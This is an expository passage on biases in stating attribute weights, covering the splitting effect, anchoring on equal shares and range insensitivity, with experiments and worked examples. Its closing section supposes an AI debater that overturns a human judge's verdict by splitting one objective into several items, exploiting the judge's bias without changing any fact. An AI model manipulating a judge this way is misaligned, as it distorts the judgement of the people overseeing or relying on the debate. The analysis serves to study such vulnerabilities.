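When habitat is a single objective, its stated weight is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2/3 = 0.227. When it is split into four parts, each has a true weight of 0.05 and a stated weight of 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2/6 = 0.073, and the four add up to 0.293. Habitat gains 0.067 because it now receives four of six equal shares of the 0.2 instead of one of three.

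In the formula, the gain depends on the number of lines, not on the objective's true weight. If the analyst had split cost into four parts instead, its total would also have risen by 0.067, from 0.467 to 0.533. Each further part adds less than the one before. Habitat's total is 0.26 with two parts, 0.293 with four and 0.327 with ten, and it can never exceed 0.36. Under the formula, splitting an objective also never lowers its weight.

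Jacobi and Hobbs tested their model on employees of an electric utility, who weighted environmental and economic attributes of plans for expanding the electricity system. Each person gave two sets of weights, one flat and one hierarchical. Comparing a person's two sets gives an estimate of that person's bias.

The simplified formula shows how such an estimate could work. In hierarchical weighting, the judge compares habitat with two other objectives and gives it a weight of 0.227, which its four parts then share. In flat weighting, the same judge gives the four parts a total of 0.293. The difference of 0.067 should equal λ × (4/6 − 1/3), so λ is 0.2. Subtracting the equal share, 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.067, from the hierarchical weight and dividing by 0.8 gives (0.227 − 0.067)/0.8 = 0.20, which is the true weight.

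Jacobi and Hobbs found a bias consistent with anchoring and used their model to estimate corrected weights. They then compared how the plans ranked under the original and corrected weights, and calculated the value a decision-maker would lose by relying on the original ones. The study is valuable because its subjects were professionals weighting attributes in their own field. But the corrected weights are right only if the model is. Suppose a judge raises habitat's weight from 0.227 to 0.293 because the longer list reminds her of woodland, which she cares about but had forgotten. The calculation would still give λ = 0.2, and the correction would remove weight she wants habitat to have.

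Studies of other judgments give independent reasons to expect a pull towards equal shares. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that the probabilities people assign lean towards being equal across whichever events the analyst lists, which they call partition dependence. They suggest that people start with an "ignorance prior", which gives every listed event the same probability, and adjust it too little.

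Fox and Rottenstreich showed in 2003 that the wording of a question alone can suggest a partition. Asking how likely it is that Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week suggests two cases, Sunday hottest or not, each with a share of 1/2. Asking how likely it is that the hottest day next week will be Sunday suggests seven cases, each with a share of 1/7. People's answers leaned towards the share suggested by the wording. If the true probability is 1/7 and λ is 0.2, the simplified formula gives 0.21 for the first wording and 0.14 for the second. A preregistered replication, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, supported the effect overall but found that it depended more on context than expected. The formula has the same general form as the model in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, which adds the evidence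 for an event to a prior belief that the events are equally likely.

Choices about money and consumption follow a similar pattern. In *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* (Fox, Ratner and Lieb, 2005), the grouping of options affected how people divided money among beneficiaries, spread pleasant experiences over future periods and picked items from a menu. The effect was weaker in people with more relevant experience and in those with stronger or more accessible preferences. In the formula, λ differs from person to person and should be small for someone who knows what they want. This may partly explain why Marttunen and colleagues found no equalising in their field cases, where many participants had strong views.

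A more direct test used attribute weights. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2021), in *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making*, asked 146 university students to weight attributes for choosing a mode of public transport. They compared five methods, each in a flat and a hierarchical version:

- SMART and swing weighting
- point allocation, in which the judge divides a fixed number of points
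- the Analytic Hierarchy Process
- the best-worst method, in which the judge compares every attribute with the most and the least important one

The Analytic Hierarchy Process and the best-worst method showed less equalising than the other three, and hierarchical weighting reduced it in all five.

The experiment supports a tendency towards equal weights, but a model with a single λ does not easily explain the differences between methods. The methods used the same attributes, so the equal shares in the flat versions were also the same, and the strength of the pull towards them must depend on how the analyst asks for the weights. Less even weights are not necessarily more accurate, because a method can also push weights too far apart.

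Marttunen and colleagues count the growing ratio between the largest and smallest weights in Weber and colleagues' experiment as evidence against equalising, but the ratio can also grow under a partial pull towards equality. In the flood table, the stated weight of cost is 2.1 times that of the lightest attribute when habitat is whole and 5.9 times when it is split into four parts. Anchoring makes both ratios smaller than the true ones, which are 2.5 and 10, but the stated ratio still grows.

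### The numbers mainly show an order

In the additive model, a judge's numbers measure how much each swing is worth. Pöyhönen doubts that people use numbers this way. In her example, someone gives four attributes 10, 20, 40 and 70 points with SMART, which starts from the least important attribute, and 70, 80, 90 and 100 points with swing weighting, which starts from the most important.

The two methods rank the attributes in the same order but give them very different weights. Dividing each attribute's number by the total (140 for SMART, 340 for swing weighting) gives the most important attribute a weight of 0.50 with SMART and 0.29 with swing weighting. The least important gets 0.07 and 0.21, respectively. Pöyhönen concludes that people move up or down in nearly even steps from the number they start with, and that the method largely determines how far apart the weights are.

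An experiment on verbal answers supports the same conclusion. The Analytic Hierarchy Process lets judges compare attributes in words, which the analyst converts into numbers. "Strongly more important" means five times as important on the usual scale and 2.33 times on an alternative one. Pöyhönen reports that subjects chose this phrase about equally often on both scales, in 22 per cent of comparisons on the first and 18 per cent on the second. If they had measured ratios in their heads, they should have changed their wording to suit the scale. With only two attributes, the phrase gives the more important one a weight of 0.83 on the first scale and 0.70 on the second. The Analytic Hierarchy Process may therefore have produced less even weights in the experiment by Rezaei and colleagues because its scale spreads them out.

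Such habits can produce a splitting effect even when what the judge cares about hasn't changed. Suppose a judge gives cost, homes and habitat 100, 90 and 80 points. Habitat's weight is 80/270, or 0.30. The analyst then splits habitat into marsh and woodland, and the judge continues the descending pattern, giving them 80 and 70 points. Their combined weight is 150/340, or 0.44. To be consistent, the judge should have divided the original 80 points between them. Cost and homes still have 100 and 90 points, but their weights have dropped from 0.37 and 0.33 to 0.29 and 0.26, because the weights must sum to one.

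Splitting changes the weight partly because people don't fully adjust their numbers to the strength of their preferences. Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen call this the "unadjustment phenomenon" in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*. Normalisation, which makes the weights sum to one, then spreads the error to every other attribute.

Unlike the anchoring formula, this explanation allows a split to reduce an objective's weight, as happened to cost under SMARTER. Both a rise and a fall can occur with only two objectives. If a consistent judge values X at 0.4 and Y at 0.6, SMARTER's rank-order centroid formula gives them weights of 0.25 and 0.75.

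If the analyst splits X into halves worth 0.2 each, Y stays first and the halves of X rank second and third, so X's total rises from 0.25 to 0.39. If the analyst splits Y instead, its halves are worth 0.3 each and rank second and third behind X, so Y's total drops from 0.75 to 0.39.

Ordinary judges assign their own numbers to each rank instead of calculating rank-order centroid weights, so the effect of splitting on their weights depends on those numbers. The table compares the formula with two simple ways of assigning them. One judge gives the lowest rank 10 and doubles the number at each step up, and the other gives the top rank 100 and subtracts 10 at each step down.

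| Numbers used | X whole | X split | Y whole | Y split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-order centroid | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| 10, 20, 40 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| 100, 90, 80 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

Splitting X raises its weight in every row. Splitting Y lowers its weight in the first two rows, where first place gets a much higher number than second, and raises it in the third, where the numbers are close together. If people tend to use widely spaced numbers with SMART and closely spaced ones with swing weighting, as in Pöyhönen's example, splitting a leading objective should lower its weight more often with SMART.

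Splitting a leading objective doesn't lower its weight if the objective is important enough. If Y were worth 0.9 and X 0.1, both halves of Y would still outrank X, and the rank-order centroid formula would raise Y's total weight from 0.75 to 0.89. An objective that is only narrowly ahead is most at risk of losing weight, because its parts are likely to rank below a rival that hasn't been split.

Pöyhönen suggests that ordinal answers and normalisation also cause several other distortions. One occurs in conjoint analysis, a market research technique that infers attribute weights from people's judgments of whole products. An attribute such as price tends to seem more important when the products include more levels of it. Another distortion is people's failure to adjust weights when ranges change. That failure may contribute to the splitting effect itself, since marsh and woodland each cover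 a shorter range than habitat did. Pöyhönen presents this shared explanation as a proposal that still needs full testing.

Some of the evidence for anchoring on equal shares also suggests a broader kind of anchoring. A judge who counts down from 100 anchors on that starting number rather than on equal shares. In *Cognitive Biases and Mitigation Strategies within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun (2026) investigates another possible anchor, the most important attribute in trade-off weighting. The analyst compares this attribute with each of the others in turn, and Sun hypothesises that this repeated use makes it an implicit anchor.

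### Telling the explanations apart

An ordinary splitting effect is weak evidence for any one explanation, since all three can produce it. Swing weights make the explanations even harder to tell apart. Suppose the SMART weights in Pöyhönen's example, from 0.50 down to 0.07, were that person's true weights. The swing weights, from 0.29 down to 0.21, would then look like anchoring on equal shares with a λ of about 0.8, even if the person had simply made each score ten points lower than the last.

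Decreases in weight after splitting are more informative than increases. They can't occur under the simplified anchoring formula, and salience can explain them only if extra detail can make an objective seem less important to a judge. If judges' answers reflect only rank order, a leading objective should lose weight when its parts rank below a competitor. Some individuals' weights did fall in the 2001 experiment, which favours the rank explanation over the simplest versions of the other two. But people rarely give the same numbers when they answer the same question twice, so some decreases would occur by chance. A stronger test would check whether the decreases are concentrated among objectives that had been narrowly ahead.

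The order of the unsplit attributes also helps show why the weights change. In the example with X and Y, splitting Y puts X ahead of Y in total weight although the judge's preferences haven't changed. Rank-only answers can therefore explain why whole objectives change places, but not why a judge would rank cost above homes before habitat is split and homes above cost afterwards. If that reversal happened regularly, either the split would be changing what judges think about, as salience implies, or their answers would be unstable.

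When the order stays the same, the amount of weight the other attributes lose can help distinguish anchoring from salience. Suppose splitting raises habitat's weight from 0.227 to 0.293. Under the anchoring formula, cost and homes each lose 0.033, whatever their weights. Under salience, habitat gains support while cost and homes keep theirs, so their losses are proportional to their weights, about 0.040 for cost and 0.026 for homes. These differences are small, so an experiment would need many subjects or a tree with very uneven weights.

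In the experiments that Marttunen and colleagues review, hierarchical weights varied more than flat weights. The anchoring formula does not generally predict this difference when λ is the same in both procedures. For example, if the true weights are 0.49, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.09, in two branches of two, a λ of 0.2 gives a largest weight of 0.44 and a smallest of 0.12 in both. The difference does appear in this example if people's answers reflect only rank order. The largest rank-order centroid weight is 0.52 in flat weighting and 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56 in hierarchical weighting. Anchoring could still explain the difference if people adjust more fully when they compare only two items.

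Holistic ratings seem to favour the salience explanation. Judges who rate whole plans have no list of weights to divide equally and no attribute numbers to put in order, so the overweighting that Weber and colleagues found with holistic techniques must have another source. The evidence isn't decisive, because people may also give ratings that mainly show the rank order of the plans, and Pöyhönen links such answers to distortions in conjoint analysis.

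Comparing experts with novices would be less useful for telling anchoring from salience, because a smaller splitting effect among experts would fit both. Fox and colleagues' results suggest that experts rely less on equal shares, but experts are also less likely to need reminding that habitat includes woodland.

A better experiment would add detail without adding an attribute. One group would weight cost, homes and "habitat", and another would weight cost, homes and "habitat (marsh and floodplain woodland)". If judges anchor on equal shares, the two groups should give the same weights, because both lists have three attributes. The weights should also match if judges' answers reflect only how they rank the attributes, unless the longer label changes the order. If salience matters, the longer label should get more weight, at least from judges who had not been thinking of woodland. In Weber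 and colleagues' trees, detail and the number of attributes increased together, so their results cannot separate the two effects. A third group, weighting marsh and woodland as separate attributes, would show how much weight the extra attribute adds when judges have read the same words.

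## Do weights follow the range of outcomes at stake?

When the habitat scale shrinks from 400 hectares to 240, a consistent judge lowers habitat's weight from 0.20 to 0.13, because the best level is now less of an improvement on the worst. To measure how much of this correction people make, von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, developed the range sensitivity index (RSI). In the form that Monat gives,

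RSI = [w′/(1 − w′) − w/(1 − w)] ÷ [w*/(1 − w*) − w/(1 − w)]

Here w is the old weight, w′ is the weight the judge gives after the range changes, and w* is the weight the judge should give. The index is 0 if the judge changes nothing and 1 if the judge corrects fully. It is negative if the weight moves the wrong way and greater than 1 if the judge overcorrects.

Each fraction is one attribute's weight divided by the combined weight of all the others. For habitat, this ratio starts at 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. The new scale covers 60 per cent of the old one, so the ratio should fall to 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15, which corresponds to the weight of 0.13. If the judge answers 0.18 instead, the ratio is 0.18/0.82 = 0.22 and the RSI is (0.22 − 0.25)/(0.15 − 0.25) = 0.3. The judge has made three tenths of the correction, and at the judge's weights a hectare is now worth about $146,000 instead of $100,000.

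### Experiments with stated weights

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, gave 24 psychology students two decisions, choosing an apartment and choosing a site for a liquefied natural gas plant. Each decision had five options and six attributes. The students weighted the attributes with SMART, then weighted them again after the researchers lengthened or shortened the range of one attribute. In the apartment decision, that attribute was the number of break-ins per year, which ranged from 0 to 20 in one version and from 0 to 15 in the other. The researchers explicitly told the students to take ranges into account.

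Four students could not follow the instructions, which left 20 students and 40 changes of weight to examine. The weight moved in the right direction in 19 cases and in the wrong direction in 16, and stayed the same in five. Where the range grew, the weight should have risen from 0.21 to 0.28 on average, but it reached only 0.22. Where the range shrank, the weight should have fallen from 0.28 to 0.23, but it stayed at 0.28. Only one of the 40 answers was exactly right, and it came from a student whose weight of 0.028 did not need to change.

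Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt point out that the required changes were small, so ordinary variation between answers could have hidden a real adjustment. The errors also had little effect on the decisions, since the student's own weights picked the same best option as the correct weights in 37 of the 40 cases.

The second experiment therefore used a larger change and a much simpler problem. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt showed 69 students three cars that differed only in fuel economy and weight. The experimenter considered fuel economy twice as important, given a range of 10 to 30 miles per gallon. The students then had to imagine that every car's mileage had doubled, so that the range was 20 to 60. The weights should have changed from 0.67 and 0.33 to 0.80 and 0.20.

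One group of 34 students answered an open question about whether the weights should change. Twenty-four said no, and five gave exactly the right answer. The other 35 students read an explanation of why the weights should change and then had to say in which direction. Thirteen of them gave weights that did not add up to one. Of the 21 who gave a usable answer and a direction, 14 chose the wrong direction.

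Some of those 14 may have been thinking about fuel bills. Driving 100 miles takes 10 gallons at 10 miles per gallon and 3.3 gallons at 30, a difference of 6.7 gallons. At 20 and 60 miles per gallon, the difference is 3.3 gallons. Measured in fuel used, the range has halved, so fuel economy should get less weight. The experimenter's scores rose evenly with mileage, which rules out this reading, but a student could easily have missed that. It is harder to justify the answers of the 24 students who wanted no change at all.

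Von Nitzsch and Weber later tested two methods. In the direct ratio method, the judge states how many times as important one attribute is as another. In the regression procedure, the analyst infers the weights statistically from judgments about options. People adjusted their weights too little with both methods, but they came closer to the required adjustment with the regression procedure. Monat reports RSIs between 0.17 and 0.75 for this study, with a mean of 0.34, although elsewhere in the article he puts the typical adjustment at about half of what the theory requires. He gives nearly the same figures, 0.07 to 0.73 with a mean of 0.34, for a 2005 study by Gedenk and Sattler.

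In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, Fischer (1995) compared direct importance weighting, swing weighting and trade-off weighting in two experiments. In *Measuring value tradeoffs*, Baron (2000) describes the task as a choice between jobs. Starting salaries ranged from $25,000 to $35,000, and annual vacation ranged either from 10 to 20 days or from 5 to 25. A difference of 20 vacation days should be worth about twice as much as a difference of 10, relative to the same $10,000 difference in salary.

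When Fischer asked people directly how important each attribute was, doubling the vacation range did not raise the weight of vacation. Swing and trade-off weights responded to the range, but by less than the theory requires. The table shows the RSIs Monat reports for the three methods and what they imply for the habitat example, where the weight should fall from 0.20 to 0.13.

| Method | RSI | Habitat's new weight | Implied value of a hectare |
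|---|---|---|---|
| Direct importance weighting | 0.12 | 0.19 | $159,000 |
| Swing weighting | 0.62 | 0.16 | $125,000 |
| Trade-off weighting | 0.63 to 0.78 | 0.16 to 0.15 | $125,000 to $115,000 |
| Full correction | 1 | 0.13 | $100,000 |

Even the best method leaves a hectare overvalued by about 15 per cent. But the first two rows differ much more than swing and trade-off weighting do, so an analyst gains most by no longer asking about importance in the abstract.

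### Why the question matters

Fischer explains the differences with his value comparison hypothesis. The more a question forces the judge to compare values or differences in value across attributes, the more the weights will respond to the range. Someone can say that salary is more important than vacation without considering the range of either. Swing and trade-off questions require comparing a given amount of salary with a given number of vacation days, so they are very hard to answer without considering how many days are at stake.

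In *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, Lin (2013) tested the hypothesis on another method, the Analytic Hierarchy Process. The weights from this method and from direct ratios changed significantly less with the range than swing and trade-off weights did. This helps to clarify which kind of comparison matters, because the Analytic Hierarchy Process has people compare pairs of attributes by importance, not by how much a particular change in each is worth.

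Lin tried to reduce the bias by having participants start at the bottom of the hierarchy, as Marttunen and colleagues recommend for keeping the ranges in view. Lin's result suggests that seeing the ranges is not enough if people can still ignore them when answering the question.

In a 1996 experiment that Baron describes, he and Greene asked people to name a tax and a percentage cut in the purchase of land for national parks that mattered equally to them, rather than how much tax they would pay to prevent a 10 per cent cut. Choosing both amounts reduced the insensitivity further than trade-off weighting did. This fits Fischer's hypothesis, because an answer with two amounts can't be about parks or money in general.

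A method that responds well to the range can still have other faults. In Fischer's experiments, trade-off weighting gave the most important attribute more weight than the other two methods did, and we can't tell from the RSI which method's weight was correct. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, examine another possible source of error in trade-off weighting.

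### When people judge whole options

Monat also cites a 1991 paper by Beattie and Baron, in which five of six experiments found that the range had no effect on attribute weights. Baron's later account of the work suggests that people do not ignore ranges, although this result, taken at face value, would be some of the strongest evidence that they do. The participants rated whole options that varied on two attributes, such as the price of a purchase and the travel time to make it. From these ratings, Beattie and Baron calculated how much of one attribute made up for a change in the other.

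That exchange rate should not depend on the range. If a judge's ratings imply $100,000 per hectare on both the 400-hectare and the 240-hectare scales, the weight of the whole scale has changed as it should, and the RSI is 1. Beattie and Baron's five experiments therefore show people being consistent. The same may be true of a 1976 experiment by Levin, Kim and Corry, in which participants rated students' overall performance from their exam grades. Monat also lists that experiment as showing no range sensitivity.

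According to Monat, Beattie and Baron did find a substantial range effect in one case, when the attributes were leadership and interpersonal skills on arbitrary scales that they had designed so that participants could not connect them to anything they knew. Baron mentions similar effects for exam grades. A ten-point difference means more if all the scores lie between 20 and 50 than if they run from 0 to 60, so it is reasonable to use the range to interpret it. The meaning of a hectare or a dollar doesn't depend on the range in this way.

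Other researchers found range effects where there was no such excuse. Baron cites Mellers and Cooke's 1994 work, in which the attributes included the distance from an apartment to campus. He also found that exchange rates can depend on the size of the numbers even when the range stays the same. In one of his experiments, 53 people said how much money they would pay to save travel time, or how much time they would spend to save money, when buying a CD player or a television that cost three times as much. In all four pairs of questions, an hour was worth roughly twice as much when the purchase was the television. In one pair, it was worth about $16 for the CD player and about $29 for the television. Baron attributes this to people judging a saving as a proportion of the price. These results made him more pessimistic about using ratings of whole options to measure trade-offs.

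Yeung and Soman (2005), in *Attribute Evaluability and the Range Effect*, suggest why the range matters more for some attributes than for others. When people have no standard of their own for judging a number, they compare it with the other options. A shopper knows what $200 means but may have no idea whether a harmonic distortion of 0.013 per cent is good for a sound system. The range of values on display should therefore affect the shopper's judgment of distortion more than their judgment of price.

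To test this, Yeung and Soman asked 120 students to compare two handheld computers, a better one at $543 and a cheaper one at $441. The students also saw four other models, whose prices and quality covered either a narrow or a wide range. The researchers made price easy to evaluate by stating it as a single figure, or hard to evaluate by giving only the instalments, surcharges and free gifts. They made quality easy to evaluate by adding an overall rating, or hard to evaluate by listing only screen size and memory. The students marked their preference from 1 for the cheaper model to 9 for the better one.

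| | Narrow range | Wide range |
|---|---|---|
| Price easy, quality hard | 6.27 | 4.53 |
| Price hard, quality easy | 4.73 | 6.27 |
| Both easy | 6.00 | 6.13 |
| Both hard | 6.20 | 6.13 |

When quality was hard to evaluate and price was easy, widening both ranges made the quality difference seem smaller but the price difference seem almost the same, so preference moved towards the cheaper model. Making price the harder attribute reversed the shift. When both were easy or both were hard, the range did not affect preferences. Yeung and Soman could not explain why widening the ranges did not make the two differences seem clearly smaller to students who found both attributes hard. Each of the eight conditions had about 15 students, so small effects would have been difficult to detect.

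Monat describes this result as greater sensitivity to range for attributes that are easier to evaluate. This agrees with Yeung and Soman if Monat means the sensitivity of weights, though it sounds like the opposite of what they say. When a fixed difference has the same value in any set of options, the weight of the whole scale must grow with its range. In the flood example, a judge who knows what $10 million means but has never seen 100 hectares of marsh would probably adjust the weight of cost better than the weight of habitat.

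A fixed difference counts for less when the range is wide, both when people under-adjust their weights and in Yeung and Soman's experiment. Economists call this normalisation. They also have evidence for the reverse, called contrast, in which people give extra attention to the attribute on which the options differ most. In *Range Effects in Economic Choice*, Bondi, Csaba and colleagues (2025) tested when each effect occurs.

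Bondi and colleagues asked 1,603 people online to rank four contracts for small tasks. In the simple version, two contracts were the same for everyone, one paying 2.20 for nine tasks and the other 2.70 for twelve. The other two created a wide range of either pay (0.10 to 4.80) or work (one to twenty tasks). In this version, the range had no clear effect on how people ranked the two fixed contracts. When the researchers added two more kinds of task to every contract, people gave too much weight to whichever attribute had the wide range. The same happened with the simple contracts in another treatment, where people had to decide under time pressure.

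These were choices, not stated weights, so they do not contradict Fischer's figures, but they make it risky to predict a choice from the RSI alone. A judge who states weights for a widened scale will probably give each unit too little value, while one who must choose quickly between complicated options may give it too much.

### Do people mean a general importance?

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggested that their students may not have been making a mistake about ranges. People can usually rank attributes by importance before they have seen any options, so they may already have a plausible set of options in mind. If so, their answers should change only when something radically alters what is plausible, and removing a few apartments with many break-ins from a list does not do that.

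On this view, the analyst makes the error by multiplying a weight that refers to a wide, unstated range by scores from a narrow one. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt saw two ways to avoid this. The analyst could drop the word "importance" and ask about specific changes, as Fischer later did, or accept the general weights and build scales that cover the plausible range.

Monat develops the second idea and adds a reason why people resist changing their weights. Lowering the weight of safety because all the options are about equally safe can feel like admitting that safety doesn't matter. Using a bridge example, Schoner, Wedley and Choo argued that safety becomes unimportant once every design far exceeds the safety standard. Monat replies that safety remains vital to the person deciding and that only the small differences in safety become unimportant. In the additive model, a low weight on safety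 means only that these differences are unimportant.

He also asked 42 people to rate the food at two restaurants from 0 to 10, without telling them what the ends of the scale meant. Of these, 88 per cent said they had compared the two with other restaurants they knew. In a similar exercise with cars, 93 per cent relied on what they knew about cars outside the choice. This supports the idea that people use a wider frame of reference when they score options. It doesn't show that they use the same frame when they weight attributes, and it relies on people's own accounts of how they reached their ratings.

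The general view explains direct importance weights well, since it predicts an RSI near zero. It has more trouble with evidence from other kinds of questions. In a 1990 study that Monat also cites, Goldstein varied the range of apartment rents, found that people did adjust their weights, and concluded that they do not hold on to a general meaning of importance. Von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on people's "intuitive range" were no better than weights based on other ranges, although a range that people naturally have in mind should produce better ones. Monat objects that the researchers had not asked people for their most extreme best and worst levels, so the intuitive ranges were still local.

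Baron describes a similar failure in questions that do not mention importance. In a study by Jones-Lee, Loomes and Philips, people said how much they would pay for car safety devices. They offered only about 20 per cent more for a device that prevented 12 injuries per 100,000 people than for one that prevented four. If they offered $100 for the smaller reduction, they would offer $120 for the larger one, which is $10 rather than $25 for each injury prevented per 100,000 people. A general notion of importance may have influenced their answers, but the question gave exact amounts and concerned a specific purchase, so they were not simply answering a different question from the one the researchers had asked. Swing weights also suggest that misreading the question is not the full explanation, because an RSI of 0.62 leaves more than a third of the correction undone even when the judge compares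 specific changes.

### When a 1 per cent price difference decides

Monat uses three cars to show how under-adjustment can change a decision. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The prices differ by only $200, but on a local scale the cheapest car scores 10 and the most expensive scores 0. The table shows each car's levels, with local scores in brackets, and its total under each of three sets of weights.

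| | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $16,100 (0) | $16,000 (5) | $15,900 (10) |
| Miles per gallon | 26 (10) | 23 (2.5) | 22 (0) |
| Performance | 8 (10) | 5 (0) | 5 (0) |
| Style | 7 (10) | 5 (3.3) | 4 (0) |
| Total with price at 0.70 (RSI 0) | 3.0 | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| Total with price at 0.51 (RSI 0.62) | 4.9 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Total with price at 0.18 (RSI 1) | 8.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

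The weight of 0.7 applies to a price range of $8,000, from $20,000 to $12,000. A saving of $200 is one fortieth of that range, so it is worth 0.7/40 = 0.0175. By the same weights, the Accord's better fuel economy, performance and style are together worth about 0.08, or roughly $900, so the buyer should be willing to pay $200 more for them. Yet with an RSI of 0.62, the figure Monat reports for swing weighting, the Cavalier still scores higher.

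The Accord scores 10 on everything except price, and the Cavalier scores 10 on price and 0 on everything else, so the choice between them depends only on whether price has more than half the weight. Price has more than half whenever the RSI is below about 0.63.

An RSI of 0.62 still leaves a large error here because the range has shrunk so much. The ratio of price's weight to the other weights should fall from 2.33 to 0.22, but 62 per cent of that change brings it only to 1.03, nearly five times the correct value. In the flood example, where the range shrinks by less than half, the same RSI leaves a hectare overvalued by only a quarter.

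Nobody measured the buyer's RSI in this example, though. Monat took a figure from other experiments and applied it to a range that had shrunk to a fortieth of its size. People may well notice that a $200 difference is trivial for a car even if they barely react when a vacation range doubles.

### Scales based on wider experience

To fix this, Monat proposes replacing local scales with global ones. The analyst asks the judge which price should score 10 and which should score 0. The judge then gives ordinary importance weights, which don't change with the options.

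For the three cars, a scale from $20,000 to $12,000 gives prices scores of 4.875, 5 and 5.125. With fuel economy on a scale from 12 to 35 miles per gallon and the original weights, the Accord's total is 5.5, the Saturn's is 5.0 and the Cavalier's is 4.9. (Monat's own totals put the Accord further ahead because he uses slightly different weights and keeps the local scores for performance and style.)

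He compared the two approaches in an experiment with 42 graduate students and staff at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, using the same three cars at about $23,000. With global scales and importance weights, everyone's answers ranked the Accord first, the Saturn second and the Cavalier third. With local scales and swing weights, the answers of 41 participants still ranked the Accord first, but those of six ranked the Cavalier ahead of the Saturn. Two thirds of the participants preferred giving importance weights, and 21 per cent preferred giving swing weights.

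Monat repeated the comparison in 2009 with televisions and electric guitars. For the televisions, both methods always ranked the same model first, but the second-best model came ahead of the third for 100 per cent of people with global scales and 77 per cent with local ones. For the guitars, the corresponding figures were 98 and 95 per cent, a difference too small to mean much. Few people had given the price of the guitars a high swing weight, so there was little error to correct.

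Swing weighting therefore picked the wrong winner for only one person in the three experiments, which is much less alarming than the worked example. Price also had a median importance weight of only about a third in the car and television experiments, compared with the assumed 0.7 in the example.

The disagreements about second place are also less clearly errors than Monat suggests. He chose options with almost identical prices and treated the one that was better on other attributes as the right answer. But the Saturn beats the Cavalier by only one mile per gallon and one point of style, and their performance ratings are the same. Someone who cares little about style could reasonably prefer to save $100. Monat notes that the people whose two methods disagreed had given price a high swing weight (a median of 0.33, against 0.11 for the others), and he takes this as evidence that they had not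 lowered the weight enough. But the Cavalier's only advantage is its price, so anyone who ranked it above the Saturn had to have a fairly high price weight, whether by mistake or not.

Global scales make small price differences count for very little, which is an advantage when those differences matter little. Monat built all three experiments around such cases, so the experiments could not show the opposite error, where a wide scale makes a difference the judge cares about count for too little.

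The experiments also changed the scale and the question at the same time. Monat did not test swing weights on a global scale, although other researchers use that combination. He worries that it would correct for the range twice, but in the additive model it would not, because a judge who compares an $8,000 saving with a move from the worst to the best style gives the weight that the model needs for those scales.

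Importance weights on a global scale are correct only if the judge had the same endpoints in mind when weighting and when naming the best and worst levels. Monat presents this as a hypothesis that still needs testing. The endpoints varied widely between people. In the car experiment, the worst price ranged from $22,000 to $60,000 and averaged about $31,000, while the best price averaged about $18,000. The lowest answer was below the price of every car on the list.

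Those endpoints determine how much a dollar counts. If price has a weight of 0.35 and the scale runs from $31,000 to $18,000, saving $1,000 adds 0.027 to a car's value. If the judge has recently read about expensive cars and names $60,000 as the worst price, the same saving adds only 0.008, unless the judge also raises the weight. But the remedy relies on the weight staying fixed. Monat acknowledges that anchoring and how easily examples come to mind could influence global scales, but leaves the question to later research. His experiments don't show that people find it easier to keep these endpoints steady than to adjust a weight.

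## How could a debater use these effects to change a verdict?

In the experiments on value weights, people stated their weights in response to an analyst's questions about apartments, cars or power plants, and nobody was trying to persuade them. Any claim about how a debater could exploit the splitting effect or range insensitivity is therefore an inference from these studies, and it holds only if a judge in a debate makes the same kinds of error.

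Suppose one AI system argues for the levee and another for the wetland plan, and they agree on all the facts. The levee is $40 million cheaper, while the wetland plan protects 100 more homes and keeps 240 more hectares of habitat. With true weights of 0.50 for cost, 0.30 for homes and 0.20 for habitat, the levee wins by 0.59 to 0.54. The wetland's debater has to overturn the 0.05 lead without changing any of the figures.

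### Splitting habitat

The debater could replace "habitat" with four places that contain it: the upper river, the lower river, the lake shore and the estuary. Each has at most 100 hectares, so together they cover the same 400. The levee keeps 20 hectares in each place and the wetland plan keeps 80, so they score 0.2 and 0.8 on every part, as they do on habitat as a whole.

Suppose also that the judge's weights shift a fifth of the way towards equal weights, as in the simplified anchoring formula with λ = 0.2. The table shows the resulting weights and totals. The last column shows what happens when the opponent responds by splitting cost into four parts as well.

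| | Nothing split | Habitat in four parts | Habitat and cost in four parts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of cost | 0.467 | 0.433 | 0.489 |
| Weight of homes | 0.307 | 0.273 | 0.262 |
| Weight of habitat | 0.227 | 0.293 | 0.249 |
| Levee's total | 0.572 | 0.542 | 0.572 |
| Wetland plan's total | 0.552 | 0.572 | 0.552 |

The levee wins when habitat is one item, but splitting habitat into four items reverses the verdict. The split also raises the value of a hectare implied by the judge's weights from about $121,000 to $169,000, though nobody has argued that a hectare is worth more.

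Even two parts are enough to change the verdict. If the debater lists only marsh and woodland, as in the earlier example, the wetland plan wins by 0.561 to 0.556.

The λ of 0.2 is only an illustration. When habitat is split into four parts, the wetland plan wins at any λ above 0.125. Above one third, it wins even when habitat is a single item, because the pull is strong enough to give habitat too much weight without a split. Splitting also changes the verdict only when the plans are close. With the same scores and a λ of 0.2, a four-part split can overturn a true lead of up to about 0.09.

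The debater must also choose the right objective to split. The wetland plan scores 0.4 lower than the levee on cost, 0.1 higher on homes and 0.6 higher on habitat, an average lead of 0.1. A pull towards equal weights favours the plan with the better average across the listed items, so the debater gains only by adding items on which the wetland plan leads by more than 0.1. Splitting homes into four parts would leave the average lead at 0.1, and the levee would stay 0.02 ahead overall.

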